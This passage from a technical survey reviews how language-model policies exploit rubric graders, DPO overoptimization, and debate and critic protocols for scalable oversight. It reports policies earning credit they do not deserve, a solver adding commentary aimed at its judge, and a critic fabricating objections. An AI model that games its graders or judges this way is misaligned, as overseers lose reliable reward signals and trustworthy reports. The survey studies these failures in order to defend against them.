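Every 25 steps, the researchers calculated what share of the criteria the grader had just begun to give the policy credit for were rejected by all three panel members.

| Grader | Subject | Share of new credit that the panel rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Medicine | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| Weak | Science | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | Medicine | 15–21%, no upward trend |
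| Strong | Science | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of training with the weak grader, the policy was mostly learning to get credit it didn't deserve. This hurt its performance on HealthBench, an outside benchmark with criteria written by physicians. Its score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the policy trained with the strong grader was still improving at the end. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters exploited the weak grader about as much as the 7-billion-parameter one did.

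The weak grader made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, but the mix of mistakes was nearly the same. Both gave credit when an answer met only half of a two-part requirement, implied a claim without stating it, or covered the right topic without making the required point. Because the two graders made the same kinds of mistakes, a vote between them would not remove those mistakes.

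Other errors come from the policy's claims about its own answers. *OPD Before RL* (2026) describes regrading answers that claimed to be correct or to satisfy the rubric, with the judge instructed not to reward such claims alone. The average score fell from 0.83 to 0.42. In one late stage of training, all eight sampled answers got full marks on 41% of prompts, so the policy could learn nothing more from the rubric on those prompts.

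Mahmoud and colleagues compared the starting policy with the policy trained on medicine with the strong grader. The panel of models preferred the trained policy on 86% of prompts when judging by the rubric, but preferred the starting policy on 78% when judging the answers as a whole. The trained policy's answers were more complete, but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise.

The researchers suspect that the cause is the balance of the rubrics. About 90% of the weight rewarded an answer for containing something, and only 9% penalized errors or unwanted material. Listing every way an answer could go wrong is much harder than listing what a good one should mention. Suppose a rubric has ten equally weighted criteria, nine that require particular facts and one that requires the answer to contain nothing false. A short, accurate answer with four of the facts scores 0.5, while a longer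 answer with seven of the facts and one false claim scores 0.7.

Training with the strong grader instead of the weak one still reduced the loss in overall quality, from 2.26 to 0.95 points on a seven-point scale in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science. These results come from one training run per setting and depend on a panel of AI judges that could have weaknesses of its own, like the gold judge of Liu and colleagues.

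The weak grader's score kept rising to the end, so it couldn't be used to detect any of this. Mahmoud and colleagues found a signal that didn't need the panel. They had the policy answer with the rubric in view, then measured how likely it was to give the same answers without seeing the rubric. This likelihood had a correlation of 0.91 to 0.97 with the panel's scores within each run, and it peaked within 100 steps of them.

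Developers can also vary the rubric during training. *Rubric Dropout* removes a random part of each rubric at every training step, so the policy never trains on the same criteria for long. Removing 30 to 50% worked best, and the gold judge's score rose by up to 3% on one benchmark and 7% on another. These gains are small, but they suggest that part of the problem comes from optimizing against a fixed rubric. *RubricArmor* (2026) argues that such methods leave the rubric's defects in place, and it repairs the rubric before training instead.

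### Direct preference optimization

DPO has no evaluator to fool during training. It starts from the exact solution given earlier, in which the best policy multiplies the starting probability of each answer by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y)} + \beta \log Z$$

where $Z$ is the rescaling factor for the prompt. Every policy therefore corresponds to an *implicit reward*, the one for which it would be the best policy. The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two answers' rewards, and $Z$ cancels in the difference. DPO puts the implicit reward into the logistic loss from the first section and adjusts the policy until it predicts the overseers' choices.

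Suppose the starting policy gives the secure and insecure file-opening functions equally often, 73 out of 100 overseers prefer the secure one, and $\beta$ is 0.25. DPO's loss is lowest when the policy gives the secure function 98% of the time. Reinforcement learning would produce the same policy with a reward model that fitted the labels exactly. Dropping the reward model doesn't correct the overseers' mistakes, so if 73 of them preferred the insecure function, DPO would produce a policy that gives that one 98% of the time.

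Training without a reward model doesn't prevent overoptimization either. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts. They used DPO and two variants with different loss functions, IPO and SLiC, each with seven values of $\beta$, which controls the penalty for diverging from the starting policy. GPT-4 then compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset. As the KL divergence from the starting policy grew, the rate at which GPT-4 preferred the models' summaries rose and then fell. When the penalty allowed a large divergence, the policy usually performed best after a quarter of the first pass through the data.

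The curves resemble those for reward models. The formula that Gao and colleagues fitted to reinforcement learning, $d(a - b\log d)$, had half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. A quadratic in $d$, the shape of the best-of-*n* formula, fitted about as well as Gao's formula. The smallest model declined almost at once, and the largest declined least. IPO declined less than the other two methods.

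DPO's loss doesn't fully determine the policy, which Rafailov and colleagues give as the reason for the decline. Suppose the starting policy gives the secure function 30% of the time, the insecure one 30%, and various unlabelled answers the other 40%. With $\beta = 1$, these two trained policies have exactly the same loss:

| Policy | Secure function | Insecure function | Unlabelled answers |
|---|---|---|---|
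| Starting policy | 30% | 30% | 40% |
| Trained policy A | 43.8% | 16.2% | 40% |
| Trained policy B | 7.3% | 2.7% | 90% |

DPO's loss depends on the ratio of the probabilities that the policy gives the two labelled answers. Two policies with the same ratio therefore have the same loss, however they distribute the rest of their probability. A reward model at least scores unfamiliar answers, even if the scores are sometimes wrong. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) notes that no theorem links a fall in DPO's loss to a rise in expected reward, though DPO can learn from answers written by any model.

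Among policies of the same size, neither the implicit reward's accuracy on the labelled pairs nor the training loss had a visible relationship to the win rate, so these usual tests were no more informative than they are for reward models. Correcting the loss for answer length changed the curve but didn't remove the decline. Smaller models relied more on length, which fits the researchers' suggestion that a model with little capacity learns the simplest feature that predicts the labels.

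The labels came from people and the win rates from GPT-4, so some of the decline may reflect differences between human and GPT-4 judgments. But *Provably Mitigating Corruption, Overoptimization, and Verbosity Simultaneously in Offline and Online RLHF/DPO Alignment* (2025) also treats corrupted labels, overoptimization and wordiness as problems that DPO shares with ordinary RLHF.

Another criticism concerns the objective itself. In *Explicit Preference Optimization*, Hu, Kong and colleagues (2025) prove that if DPO or a similar loss improves a policy on prompts where it was poor, the loss must also move the policy away from the ideal on prompts where it was already ideal. Suppose the ideal is to give answers in proportion to people's preferences, people prefer the secure function 73% of the time, and the starting policy already gives it at that rate. DPO with $\beta = 1$ raises the rate to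 88%. Reinforcement learning with a perfectly fitted reward model and the same penalty has the same solution, so the effect doesn't come from leaving out the reward model. The effect is also harmless if the aim is to give the better answer as often as possible.

### What fitting a reward model adds

If the overseer scores every answer itself, one of the two gaps in the earlier decomposition disappears, the gap $r - h$ between the reward model and the overseers. This gap comes from learning a reward model, and Lee and colleagues' comparison suggests that closing it may help.

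The gap between the overseers and the gold standard remains, and the policy now optimizes against it directly. This part of the problem appears with Wang's frozen judges, which involve no fitting, and with the rubric that left out accuracy, where the policy got worse even though the strong grader applied the criteria fairly well.

DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but the policy must still extrapolate from a limited set of labelled answers, so shift error remains in the policy. Removing the reward model removes shift error only if something reliable judges the new answers.

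Better oversight should therefore matter more when the overseer scores every answer, because no fitted model dilutes the improvement. But the overseer has to be better on the answers that training produces, and none of these experiments shows that accuracy on ordinary answers guarantees this. Updating the standard helps only if the new one has different weaknesses. Liu and colleagues recommend adversarial training, updated rubrics and several judges at once, but different judges can share weaknesses, since GPT-4.1 accepted answers that a policy had learned to write for another judge.

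The two parts are easier to separate in theory than in measurement. No study above uses the same overseer as a direct judge and as a source of labels for both a reward model and DPO, and also tracks gold reward as optimization increases.

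## Judge accuracy and trained-policy results as measures of oversight

Most studies of scalable oversight do not train a policy. Researchers have an overseer judge a fixed set of answers with and without help, then compare the verdicts with an answer key to measure *judge accuracy*. To get a *trained-policy result*, they must also train a policy on the verdicts, directly or through a reward model, and measure its gold reward.

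Judge accuracy is easy to measure and shows directly whether the help made the overseer better. But it is measured on answers from before training, and training changes the answers. It also doesn't distinguish between accepting wrong answers and rejecting correct ones. Suppose 60% of a policy's answers are correct. A lenient judge that accepts everything is 60% accurate, while a strict judge that accepts only 20% of the correct answers and 5% of the wrong ones is 50% accurate. The lenient judge has the higher accuracy even though it accepts every wrong answer.

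| Judge | Accuracy | Macro-F1 | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 60% | 0.38 | 0 |
| Strict | 50% | 0.46 | 0.21 |

The strict judge is less accurate but better for training the policy, because it rewards correct answers four times as often as wrong ones. The lenient judge rewards all answers equally, so the policy can't learn from it. Macro-F1 and the *Matthews correlation coefficient* (MCC) both rank the strict judge higher. MCC is the correlation between the verdicts and the truth, and is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts carry no information.

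Trained-policy results can mislead too. They vary with the training settings and the stopping point, and they can't show which of two overseers is better on a task the starting policy already does well. A good result also doesn't prove that the judge was good. Arcadia Alignment, which researches debate, points out that a policy can improve while judge accuracy stays the same, as long as the verdicts are informative on average.

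### Studies that measure the judge

Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018 as a way to train agents by having them play against each other. Most later experiments tested the judge without training agents this way.

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* describes *sandwiching*, the design behind many of these experiments. Researchers choose a task on which a model is more capable than ordinary participants but less capable than experts. In the inner loop, the participants try to get reliable work out of the model without expert help, and stop when they think they have succeeded. Experts then compare the resulting model with one trained under their own supervision. In the outer loop, the researchers revise the oversight method and start again. They want a method that works on the first attempt, because with a more capable future model there may be no experts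 to check the result.

Full sandwiching measures a trained model, but the paper's own experiment only let participants talk to the assistant, not train it, and used an existing answer key instead of experts. On exam questions and timed questions about stories, participants with the assistant scored about 10 points higher than the assistant alone and up to 36 points higher than they did unaided. The experiment was small, with five people per task and 100 questions each. The researchers also excluded one person from each group who had done so well without help that the assistant could add little. These two scored 84% against 57% for the others on the exam questions, and 89% against 49% on the stories. Excluding them fits the design, but it means the gains apply to overseers who know less than the model.

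The paper considers success without training nearly as strong a result as success in the full design, because researchers could probably use the participants' answers to train the model. Gao and colleagues' experiments give a reason to doubt this, because their policies eventually got worse even when the reward model had learned from perfect labels.

Work on debate usually compares it with *consultancy*, in which a single AI tries to convince the judge. The talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* describes a typical experiment, in which the judge answers a question about a story of 5,000 to 8,000 words without reading it, but the debaters can quote verified passages from it. The consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time and stands in for RLHF.

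*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) extended this comparison to nine tasks, including mathematics, logic and questions about images, using about 5 million model calls. Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy on every task. Debate's advantage over a judge answering alone depended on the task. Debate helped when the debaters could quote an article that the judge couldn't see, though it didn't beat giving the judge the article. On the other tasks, it helped a little or not at all.

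The same study also let the AI choose which answer to defend, which is closer to training, where a policy argues for whatever it has written. A consultant convinced the judge equally often whether it had chosen the right answer or the wrong one. This made the judge no more useful as a teacher than the lenient judge in the example above, even if its accuracy was fairly high because the consultant was usually right. Under debate, the judge accepted right choices slightly less often than under consultancy, but caught wrong ones much more often.

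Kenton, Siegel and colleagues say that their results are not direct evidence about training. The theory of debate covers debaters who have finished training against the judge, and theirs had not trained against it. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) did train debaters, but it still measured the judge's accuracy. Half the time, the researchers assigned its debaters a wrong answer to defend, so the debaters had no answer of their own to grade.

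### When a critic helps the judge

Elasky and colleagues treated the judge's verdict as a reward label and tested whether a critic makes it more accurate. Their judges could see the whole problem and answer, so a critic couldn't help by revealing a hidden passage. They used 976 competitive programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. The baseline was a consultant that defended its own answer. The table gives the change in the judge's macro-F1 when a critic joined, and how often judges who reached a correct verdict had checked the answer themselves.

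| Debater and judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 | Judge checked, no critic | Judge checked, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

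The last two changes are indistinguishable from zero. The third depends on the prompt's wording. With a simpler prompt, the baseline judge improved and the gain fell to 7.3 points.

Elasky and colleagues attribute this pattern to what they call a usable advantage. The critic has to be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge has to treat the critic's objection as a claim to verify. Suppose the critic reports that the file-opening function accepts a path outside the permitted directory. A judge who traces that path through the code can use the report, but one who only notes that the critic disagrees learns little. Both conditions held in the three pairings that benefited, and the judge's macro-F1 ended up within 3 points of the critic's. Both conditions failed in the other two pairings, so we can't tell from these data which one matters more.

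Every debater model was better at checking answers than at producing them, including the two whose criticism was useless, so this comparison did not predict whether criticism would help. The judge's own skill at the task was also a poor predictor. Gemini 3 Flash solved only 12.5% of the puzzles alone and benefited from a critic, while gpt-oss-20B solved 59% of the programming problems and did not.

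The evidence covers only five pairings, and Elasky and colleagues offer their condition as a hypothesis. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a summary they rewrote in June 2026, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal add a mathematics setting and explain the split differently, saying that debate helps once the judge is above a threshold of capability. Their data can't easily separate the two explanations, because the pairings that benefited were also the most capable.

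Elasky and colleagues recommend comparing critic and judge before relying on debate for labels. That check is sensible and takes little effort, but it tests an untrained critic. If developers then train the critic to win, its arguments may stop reflecting its own judgment of the answer. Elasky and colleagues trained no policy, and they caution that better labels don't guarantee a better or more robust policy.

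### Debate during policy training

In a 2026 study, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on mathematics problems similar to those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, stayed fixed during training and could solve about 66% of the problems itself. The policy began slightly below that level and soon passed it, so for most of the training a weaker model was judging a stronger one.

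The researchers compared three training signals. In the baseline, the judge read each solution alone. In debate, the judge also read an objection from a critic. The critic was the same network as the solver with different instructions, and its reward was the share of the judge's eight votes that the solver lost. The third signal was the answer key, which gives an approximate upper limit on accuracy. The table shows accuracy on problems held out from training.

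| Training signal | Runs | Peak accuracy | After the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 3 | 72.6% | Fell |
| Judge with a critic | 4 | 74.7% | Held |
| Answer key | 1 | 77.3% | Levelled off |

Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap between the baseline and the ceiling, but the gap is small and the ceiling comes from one run. The researchers estimate a 99.9% probability that debate's peak was really higher, but they acknowledge that this is overconfident because it treats several attempts at the same problem as independent. Telling 74.7% from 72.6% with 95% confidence takes roughly 3,400 separate problems for each policy.

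After accuracy peaked, the reward kept rising with the judge alone while accuracy fell, and the judge's MCC declined steadily. With a critic, the MCC held up for much longer and accuracy stayed near its peak. A developer without an answer key can't tell when to stop training, so a method that keeps accuracy near its peak is more useful than one that peaks slightly higher and then collapses.

The judge never changed, so its MCC could fall only because the solver's answers changed. The baseline solver learned to add commentary aimed at the judge instead of the mathematics. About 90% of its answers contained such commentary 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. The solver trained with debate didn't show this behaviour late in training, though it still took mathematical shortcuts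 and occasionally declared a problem flawed.

A developer can't detect the trouble by checking the judge's reward on new problems. When the judge supplied the training reward, reward on new problems stayed close to reward on the training problems, much closer than when the answer key supplied it. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues suggest that a judge's weaknesses are much the same from one problem to the next, whereas mathematical skill depends more on the problem.

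### How far the result goes

The critic became less honest during training. One version of its instructions told it to confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often did. By the end it rarely conceded that a solution was correct, because it earned reward only when the judge rejected the solution. It pointed out steps that the solver had really skipped, but it also quibbled over the wording of the problems. The debate still helped the solver.

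The benefit also depended on the critic's word limit, without which the critic won almost every exchange. Limits of 50, 100 and 150 words gave similar results, but the researchers think debate training leads players to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. They could tell that their limits worked because they had an answer key. Without one, a developer would find it harder to tell a balanced debate from one that the critic was winning unfairly.

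Some of the judge's stability may come from slower training. With a lower learning rate and half of each batch going to the critic, the debate solver had probably moved less from its starting point at any given step than the baseline solver. Slower training would delay the judge's decline, but it wouldn't by itself explain the higher peak. A comparison at equal KL divergence would help separate the effect of slower training from that of debate.

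Most importantly, the experiment used no learned reward model. The judge was a language model small enough to read every solution that the policy trained on, and in the debate runs it also read a new critique of each one. The experiment shows that a critic can protect a judge when a policy is optimized against it, but it did not test whether a reward model fitted to debate verdicts would keep that protection.

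In their summary, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues call debate a potentially hopeful direction for tasks that no program can check. They consider extending it to such tasks the most critical open question, because a judge may find it much harder to tell a plausible argument from a sound one when there is no single correct answer.

### Judges that start worse but decline more slowly

The researchers then weakened the judge by switching off its hidden reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than 50 words, so it could hardly solve the problems itself. They trained policies with this judge alone, with the judge and a critic, and with the judge, a critic and a rebuttal from the solver. Each extra turn made the judge's MCC more stable and the policy more accurate. With the rebuttal, the policy was nearly as accurate as the one trained with the ordinary judge and a critic.

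Its MCC was lower throughout but declined at about the same rate as the ordinary judge's. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues suggest that the rate of decline may matter more than the level, although a lower level does slow learning. Suppose one judge starts with an MCC of 0.7 and loses 0.1 every 100 steps, while another starts at 0.5 and loses 0.02 every 100 steps. The first would score higher on a test before training, but the two are level after 250 steps, and after 500 the first has fallen to 0.2 while the second is still at 0.4.

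Judge accuracy and trained-policy results can lead to different conclusions about whether to use rebuttals. Elasky and colleagues found that rebuttals made no measurable difference to their judges' verdicts, so a developer who measured only judges would drop them. Preliminary training runs with the ordinary judge supported the same conclusion. With the weakened judge, however, rebuttals made a clear difference during training, even though the players had developed some bad habits, such as bluffing and using emphatic language.

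Several other ideas did no better than the baseline. When the judge compared two solutions and picked the better one, the policy exploited it faster than before, because the judge's preference depended on more than correctness. When the solver had to write in short numbered steps, its accuracy peaked lower and then fell quickly. In preliminary runs, neither a critic that stayed fixed while the solver trained nor a debate that allowed draws did better than having no critic. The researchers conclude that the critic has to train alongside the solver.

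They also tried training only the critic, using the answer key. It learned to tell fairly well whether a solution was correct, but it improved only slowly when its reward depended on convincing the judge of the correct verdict. A critic can therefore identify the correct verdict and still fail to convince the judge, possibly because the judge's votes are noisy or because the judge keeps its initial verdict.

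### Better policies from a worsening judge

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues compare their study with a concurrent one by another team, which reports that debate made judge exploitation worse. The other team also trained a solver and a critic on mathematics with a weaker judge. The solver became more accurate, but the critic learned to attack every solution harshly, correct or not, and the judge increasingly rejected correct answers.

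These results are compatible because a judge that rejects many correct answers can still provide a useful training signal, like the strict judge in the opening example. As long as the judge rewards correct answers more often than wrong ones, the solver gets more reward by answering correctly, even if the judge rejects most of its answers. If the critic became so persuasive that the judge rejected every answer, the solver would stop learning.

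Kenton, Janzer and colleagues attribute the different outcomes partly to the tasks. The other team's starting policy, Qwen3-30B-A3B, had already nearly mastered its dataset, and they think this is why the team limited the solver's reasoning to 768 tokens. Some of the accuracy gain could then come from learning to work within that limit. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues used larger models and harder questions, and their policy still had much to learn about the problems themselves. The word limit on their critic is another likely reason, since it was designed to prevent the kind of domination the other team saw. No experiment has varied these factors one at a time.

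Other trained versions of debate have also had problems. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou used reinforcement learning to train language models in a protocol where an estimator evaluates competing provers' claims. They report misaligned incentives even though they had carefully matched the rewards to the theory's assumptions.

### Best-of-n as a stand-in for training

Training a solver and a critic together takes a lot of compute, and the result depends on many settings. In 2026, Arcadia Alignment tried to predict the effect of training from samples alone. For each question, a strong model, usually Claude Sonnet 4.6, wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. A weaker open model then read each exchange and gave the probability that the solution was correct.

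With all these scores in hand, the researchers could calculate what would happen if each side picked its best move. They worked from the inside out:

1. The critic draws *m* critiques of a solution and uses the one that lowers the judge's score most. The average score that results is the solution's value.
2. The solver draws *n* solutions and keeps the one with the highest value.
3. The researchers record how often that solution is really correct.

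Raising *n* or *m* increases the optimization pressure on one side but not the other, which is hard to do in a training run. The outcome is the accuracy of the chosen solutions, so the method is more like a trained-policy result than a test of the judge. The calls cost about $500 per question, and the main experiments covered only 28 questions.

When the solver optimized against the judge alone, the solver's accuracy fell on programming questions even as the judge's scores rose. Accuracy on logic puzzles (ARC-AGI-1) rose by about 20 points. Adding a critic countered the solver's exploitation of the judge on programming questions and formal proofs. Adding a rebuttal raised accuracy on programming questions and puzzles but lowered it on proofs. Optimizing the critic by letting it choose among 10 critiques, instead of using a random one, made no significant difference overall.

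A small example shows why choosing the best critique might not matter. Suppose the judge alone gives a flawed solution 0.9 and a correct one 0.8. After three critiques of each, the flawed solution scores 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, because one critique finds the flaw, and the correct one scores 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. Averaging these scores puts the correct solution ahead, 0.70 to 0.63. Using only the strongest critique of each widens the gap, 0.6 to 0.1, but best-of-*n* would choose the correct solution either way. If only one critique in ten found the flaw, the flawed solution would average 0.82, and the critic would have to search for a critique that found the flaw. Arcadia Alignment saw something like this on individual programming questions. In five of ten, a stronger critic helped because it could work out an input on which the program failed.

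This result is in tension with Kenton, Janzer and colleagues' experiments, in which frozen critics were no better than no critic at all. The most likely explanation is a difference in optimization pressure. Choosing among 20 solutions can't produce anything the starting model wouldn't write, whereas reinforcement learning can find a habit that defeats a fixed critic on one question and then apply it to all the others. Arcadia Alignment suggests that a trained critic may become useful only once the solver has begun to exploit the fixed one. It also notes that best-of-*n* can't show learning across questions, that the main experiments used judges that answered in a single word, and that the debaters had no hidden reasoning. Best-of-*n* is therefore better for rejecting a protocol that already fails under light pressure than for approving one for a long training run.

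### Adversarial tests of oversight

Judge accuracy is an average over the answers that a policy happens to write, while an *adversarial test* searches for answers on which the overseer fails. A red team, either people or another model, tries to write wrong answers that the overseer will accept, and the researchers record how often it succeeds.

A red team's result means little unless we know how much effort the team put in. If one attempt in 20 gets past the judge, a red team with 100 independent attempts has a 99.4% chance of getting at least one through. Two oversight methods can be equally accurate on ordinary answers and still differ greatly in how much searching it takes to defeat them.

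A hostile policy can do badly without fooling the judge more often than usual. Suppose the judge gives the same top score to 8 of 16 answers, of which 6 are correct. A policy that picks among the eight at random is right 75% of the time, while one that can identify the two wrong answers and always picks one of them is never right but gets the same score. The test has to include a policy that deliberately picks wrong answers, because an ordinary one would not reveal this weakness.

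*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* notes that debate has some misleading behavior built in, because a debater on the wrong side has to make the best case it can for a wrong answer. An otherwise helpful model then acts like a misleading one, which makes the judge's task harder and the experiment more realistic.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues ran a simple test of this kind by instructing the solver to give wrong answers. Its accuracy began much lower, but training brought it to about the same peak as before, because correct answers were the easier way to earn reward. With the weakened judge, the researchers also told the critic to mislead. The policy still reached a similar peak, but the judge did worse, and the critic kept fabricating objections throughout training. The researchers call this a relatively mild test. A policy that had learned to hide bad work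 earlier in training might be harder to correct.

A red team's adversarial tests may find failures that training would never reach, or miss failures that reinforcement learning would find over millions of attempts. They also expose rare failures that an average conceals. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction in theory. It replaces an earlier guarantee, which allowed dishonest answers on a small fraction of questions, with one that covers every question, provided the question can be broken into parts in a way that tolerates small errors.

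### Measurements for an evaluation

An evaluation of an oversight method should include the judge before training, the judge during training and the policy itself.

| Measurement | What it detects |
|---|---|
| Shares of correct and wrong answers that the judge accepts, on the starting policy's answers | Whether assistance improves the verdicts |
| The same shares on the current policy's answers, at several points in training | Errors that the policy has learned to exploit |
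| The same shares for each method at equal KL divergence, or at equal *n* | Whether a method resists optimization or only slows it down |
| Gold reward until the end of training, with an answer-key policy as the ceiling | Whether the policy improves and stays improved |

The shares of correct and wrong answers that a judge accepts are more useful than a single score such as MCC, which also changes with the policy. A judge that always accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones has an MCC of 0.62 when the policy is right 60% of the time, and 0.49 when it is right 90% of the time. An improving policy can't explain the decline that Kenton, Janzer and colleagues saw in the baseline, since the policy's accuracy was falling too.

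Researchers should also have every judge score the same saved answers. If a judge does well in a debate run, the critic may be helping it recognize misleading answers, or the solver may have stopped writing them. To find out which, researchers could show the unaided judge the solutions from the debate run, and show the assisted judge the solutions from the baseline run with new critiques. If the unaided judge does just as well on the debate run's solutions, the debate mainly changed the policy. A method that worked only by changing the policy might still be good for training but would be less useful for checking another system's work.

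To test a learned reward model, researchers would take all these measurements twice, once with the overseer judging every answer and once with a reward model fitted to a sample of the overseer's verdicts. Reward model benchmarks can't replace the second set, for the reasons Razin and colleagues give. Both sets need several random seeds.

When a task has no answer key, gold-standard grading is the most expensive part of the evaluation. Suppose researchers compared two oversight methods at four points in training and had experts grade 1,000 answers from each method at each point. At $50 per careful judgement, the 8,000 gradings would cost $400,000, not counting any repeated runs. Nearly all trained-policy results come from mathematics and code because a program can do the same grading there for almost nothing.
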